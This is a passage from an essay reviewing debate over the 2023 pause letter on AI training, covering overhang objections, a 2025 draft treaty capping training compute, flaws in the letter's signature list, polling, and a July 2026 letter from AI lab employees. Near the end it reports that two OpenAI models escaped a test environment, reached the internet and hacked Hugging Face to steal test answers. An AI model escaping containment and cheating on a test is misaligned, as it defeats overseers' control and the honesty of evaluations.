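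Belrose argued that a pause would backfire by creating an overhang, pushing work to countries with looser rules, and forcing alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She expected a repeat of the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no powerful models to study and produced theories that, in her view, turned out to be wrong or irrelevant. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers about this limit, and they told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

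Barnett now worried more about a pause that did not end. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 had become part of a plan to close every plant. He thought that as training got cheaper, only something like a global police state could keep a ban on AI going for more than a few decades. Another participant replied that governments could also ban the research that made training cheaper, which would be much easier than building a police state.

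That participant preferred a conditional pause, in which labs would carry on until a model reached a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. They would then stop until they could show that the danger would not arise. The participant argued that researchers would have stronger models to work with, and that more people would support a pause once there was clear evidence of danger. Overhang and racing would still be problems, but smaller ones than failing to stop a model that looked very dangerous. One critic objected that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the tests may act too late.

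Alexander described a similar idea, the "surgical pause", in which the leading lab or country uses its lead to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous. He recognized that nobody might know when that point had come, or how long the lead would last. He was still willing to try it, or a pause that lasted until a regulator was ready.

### The 2025 draft treaty

Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a plan for a much longer halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They wanted a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argued against waiting until dangerous abilities appeared, because nobody can predict when a model will have them. Once such a model exists, governments must control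 how people use it as well as how labs train new ones.

The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep the chips in a monitored facility. With 16 chips, a secret run would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

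To prevent an overhang, the coalition could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Factories could make enough chips to replace old ones and allow modest expansion, but not enough to stockpile. The draft also bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. These rules address Barnett's first premise, which FLI's letter did not address.

The draft treaty doesn't remove the overhang that already exists. GPT-4 used more than 20 times as much compute as the draft allows, so a country that left the treaty could make a large jump with the chips it had, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If countries destroyed their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and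 the threat of enforcement would be enough.

They answer the substitution objection by proposing to ban research on more efficient training methods as well. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations when the treaty begins would take fewer than $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small models, the limits would last longer, but the group also worries about sudden breakthroughs. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. The group counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and thinks only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work.

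The treaty would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. That project is meant to prevent the race Barnett feared at the end of a ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty might not last that long. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

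## Winning allies and risking credibility

Governments are unlikely to sign a treaty like this unless they take the danger seriously and know that other governments do too. Some supporters of the pause letter saw it as an early step toward that. They cared less about how a six-month pause would affect AI than about who would speak up because of the letter and who would cooperate later. Many critics shared this goal, but thought the letter would use up credibility that people worried about AI would need when the danger was closer.

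### Showing that many people were afraid

Mowshowitz and the physicist Jess Riedel agreed that the pause was valuable mainly as practice for later cooperation. The example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Before the conference, researchers had held off on the riskiest of these experiments because a group of scientists asked them to in an open letter. That is a close precedent, though few of the biologists had rivals with billions of dollars at stake.

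Mowshowitz's argument depends on at least some labs pausing, since labs that ignore a request get no practice at cooperating. No lab paused, so nobody has tested the argument.

Another hope for the letter depended only on signatures. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post, probably the Skype and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had helped with the letter behind the scenes. They wrote that they had wanted to create common knowledge that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it. The commenter expected 100,000 signatures, about three times as many as FLI got.

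In an interview reposted as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, Tegmark said he had repeatedly found AI researchers and tech CEOs who were anxious about existential risk but expected people to ridicule them as "Luddite scaremongerers". That fear can keep researchers quiet even when they suspect that colleagues are worried too. Tegmark said the letter's "key goal" was to move the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. A public list of names suits that purpose because everyone who reads it knows that others are reading it too.

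One LessWrong reader said a successful moratorium would be the fire alarm that AI otherwise lacked, and that the benefit would come from the headline about industry leaders agreeing. Another had called the letter alarmist and complained that it never explained why future systems would be dangerous. This reader later decided that it made little sense to take the letter literally, and that it did "an okay job" of showing that a range of people wanted slower progress.

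### Jobs, propaganda and extinction in one letter

FLI could attract more signers by mentioning more kinds of harm. Mowshowitz was very confident that it had mixed near-term harms with existential risk on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would help with both. He still wished it hadn't, since the two problems need different responses, and he partly blamed the mixture for FLI's demand that labs show their systems would have good effects in general. He agreed with the economist Adam Ozimek that a pause meant mostly to protect jobs would be a terrible proposal. The mixture also made Aaronson's question about the printing press harder to answer, because somebody who wants to pause AI over propaganda might have to admit that they would have paused the printing press too.

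Mowshowitz also complained that few of the people FLI was courting would accept the "peace offering". The linguist Emily Bender had co-written a well-known paper, cited by FLI, that called language models "stochastic parrots". According to Mowshowitz, she responded by warning people about FLI's longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that FLI kept invoking "speculative risks, ignoring the version of each problem that's already harming people". He thought the proposed remedy would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve. A LessWrong critic had noticed a tension in FLI's citations, which combined the parrots paper, about how dumb the models are, with work on existential risk, about how smart they might become.

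Others defended the broad approach. When Tristan Williams asked LessWrong readers about it, one replied that arguments about near-term harms reach a much wider audience, and that these harms would deserve attention even if humanity were certain to survive the next century. Williams wondered how a campaign that started with near-term harms would avoid drifting away from existential risk.

Bender's and Narayanan's reactions are weak evidence of how ordinary readers responded. But the mixture annoyed some of FLI's natural allies, and it hid what the organizers cared about most. In the press, Tallinn talked about existential risk and Tegmark played down jobs. FLI did not change its approach much afterward. A year later, its executive director reviewed the letter in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which listed misinformation, lost livelihoods, biological and chemical weapons, and concentrated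 power among the risks, but not extinction.

### False names and a missing consultation

The letter's list of signatories was supposed to show who was afraid, so the names had to be genuine. At first FLI added names without checking them. LessWrong readers soon found Xi Jinping on the list, with a string of honors and a misspelling of "People's". They also found Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of existential risk, who said publicly that he had not signed. FLI deleted his name, but one reader thought most of the damage to the letter's reputation was already done.

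Another reader had once run a petition asking the New York Times not to print Scott Alexander's full name. Its two organizers read every name before adding it and held back any they were unsure about. The reader estimated that checking emails would delay prominent signers by 6 to 48 hours, and offered to help FLI do it. One defender of the letter thought fake signatures would do little harm as long as the top 40 names were real, but someone replied that FLI hadn't checked even those before posting the list. FLI then stopped adding names for a while and posted a notice about the problem. Failing to check the names was probably FLI's least excusable mistake because it was so easy to avoid, though it had no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

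Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, thought FLI should have consulted the effective altruism community first. He didn't oppose the letter once it existed, but thought it was a mistake as executed. Mowshowitz welcomed feedback but didn't want the community to have a veto, given its "history of sitting around ultimately doing very little". He was glad that people had stopped worrying so much about the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever is most optimistic about a risky action takes it on everyone's behalf. He thought two more months of preparation would have been a serious delay, and that FLI might have lost its momentum. He also expected any draft circulated in the community to leak, because its forums are public. Opponents could then have attacked the letter before it had any famous signers.

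These are good reasons not to post a draft on a forum, but weaker reasons not to show it privately to a dozen people. Someone experienced with petitions would probably have noticed the missing checks within minutes.

### Crying wolf

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms. A LessWrong commenter feared that if nothing happened for five years, people would call the letter hysteria, and nobody could try again when AI became truly dangerous. Someone replied that AI was already too close to dangerous, since OpenAI was using GPT-4 for its own programming and GPT-5 might be able to build GPT-6.

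A later LessWrong post, *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, argued that most good warnings should turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a false alarm costs $c$, a disaster costs $L$, and a warning would prevent the disaster. If the disaster has probability $p$, the warning is worthwhile when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the shepherd should warn whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. Warnings given right at that threshold would be justified even though 99 out of 100 would be false alarms.

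In the best reply, a commenter pointed out that the neighbors have their own losses to weigh. If a wolf would do them only ten times as much harm as a wasted trip, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. It can then be sensible to warn them of a 5% chance, and also sensible for them to ignore the warning. By the twenty-first alarm the neighbors stay home, even if the wolf is there. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone and a government that mostly sees lost economic growth could easily be in this position.

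The post's author wanted people to keep score of predictions instead of denouncing anyone whose warning didn't come true. Keeping score would do little to settle the argument about FLI's letter, which gave no date for any catastrophe. An EA Forum writer later asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers were mostly like-minded. The writer did find some proposals to regulate models at very low levels of training compute. In 2023, for example, the non-profit The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as $10^{23}$ operations, although companies had already released models trained with more.

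At a conference in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose still said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". By then, several models had surpassed GPT-4, the limit FLI had proposed in its letter. Anyone who remembered only that could consider the letter a false alarm, regardless of what it had predicted. Aschenbrenner was therefore right that people would hold such warnings against those who gave them. But the events of 2026 suggest that if this made anyone less willing to listen, it didn't do so for long.

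### Did the letter use up political capital?

Some readers feared that the letter could damage the credibility of AI safety advocates. One suggested that if the labs ignored it and nothing bad happened, everyone might learn to ignore "those silly AI safety people". Mowshowitz agreed that a proposal with no chance of success could use up influence for nothing, but he found it odd to reject every call for coordination because nobody ever coordinates.

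In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. A LessWrong post about the results, *New survey 46% of Americans are concerned about extinction*, took its title from another question, on whether AI might end the human race. The post warned that the question about a pause mentioned 1,000 technology leaders who had signed a letter and their fear of "profound risks". A commenter added that the question mentioned nobody who disagreed.

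Support varied from poll to poll but stayed well ahead of opposition. AI Impacts, a research group that collected the results, lists one YouGov version with 58% in favor and 23% against, and another with 80% in favor and 19% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 adults on 14 April after showing them arguments on both sides, and found 51% in favor and 25% against. A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found 49% in favor of a legally enforced pause and 25% against. The mention of the letter probably inflated the 69% figure, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one in the Rethink Priorities poll, where respondents had read the case against a pause.

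Politicians did not seem to lose patience with the subject either. Six months after the letter, Axios judged that FLI had lost the fight for a pause but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Aguirre conceded that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But he could point to an executive order from President Biden that made developers share safety test results with the government, an AI safety declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

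None of this evidence isolates the effect of the letter. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 about a week earlier, and either might have produced much the same alarm without the letter. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. In a later LessWrong discussion, an OpenAI employee argued that the wave of interest in regulation could not have happened before ChatGPT, and thought that AI safety advocates in Washington had been too cautious about saying what they believed once it arrived. The evidence counts against the fear that the letter would badly damage the cause, but it can't show how much the letter helped.

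### Hostile researchers and the letter of July 2026

One LessWrong commenter expected the letter to do more harm than good by angering the researchers who make AI more capable. The commenter thought these researchers would see that nobody could stop people from training models like GPT-4 on a few chips, and might work faster if they expected legal restrictions. A defender of the letter replied that researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI mostly agreed that alignment was important, and asked who could change the conversation among researchers if Bengio couldn't.

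On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signers "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

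OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki and Kaplan. The blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 signers by 2 August. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the count below, which is from the first evening and uses LinkedIn for the number of staff.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
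| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Very few people at these companies had signed FLI's letter in 2023. If that letter turned researchers against the cause, the effect wore off. But the two letters are hard to compare, because FLI wanted employees to oppose their companies' main project, while the 2026 organizers asked for something the companies endorsed.

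The signers also had newer reasons to worry. Nolan reported that two OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its own software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Those events probably explain far more of the support than the 2023 letter does.

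Mowshowitz called the new letter the most important in years and said it made him more hopeful that humanity would survive. He praised the organizers for separating preparation from action, for talking about "pacing" instead of a pause, and for not spelling out the full existential danger. He would have been more explicit himself, but thought they had said about as much as they could without losing important signers.

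Nate Soares, who had signed FLI's letter, went through the new letter clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. The letter opened by saying that a better future with AI was "not guaranteed". Soares translated this as experts disagreeing over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and observed that a bridge with such odds of collapsing would be closed at once. He objected that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing today's security failures or preventing machines from replacing humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

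Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He defended the ambiguity about risks as deliberate and correct. This looks inconsistent with his complaint in 2023 that FLI had blurred different dangers together. The difference may be that combining the dangers changed what FLI asked for, since labs would have had to show that new systems were good for society as well as safe. In 2026 people with very different fears could support the same request. Soares was glad the statement existed and thanked its organizers.

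The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signers' published comments showed very different fears. Mowshowitz collected more of their views in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction at about 40%. Dean Ball of OpenAI envisioned a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than in 2026. Eth, the critic of FLI's consultation, said that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

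Within weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the employees' warning in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, described their proposal as "a pause button", and told the companies to pause immediately. Mowshowitz did not yet think a full pause was warranted, but said he was much less confident of that than he had been two weeks earlier.
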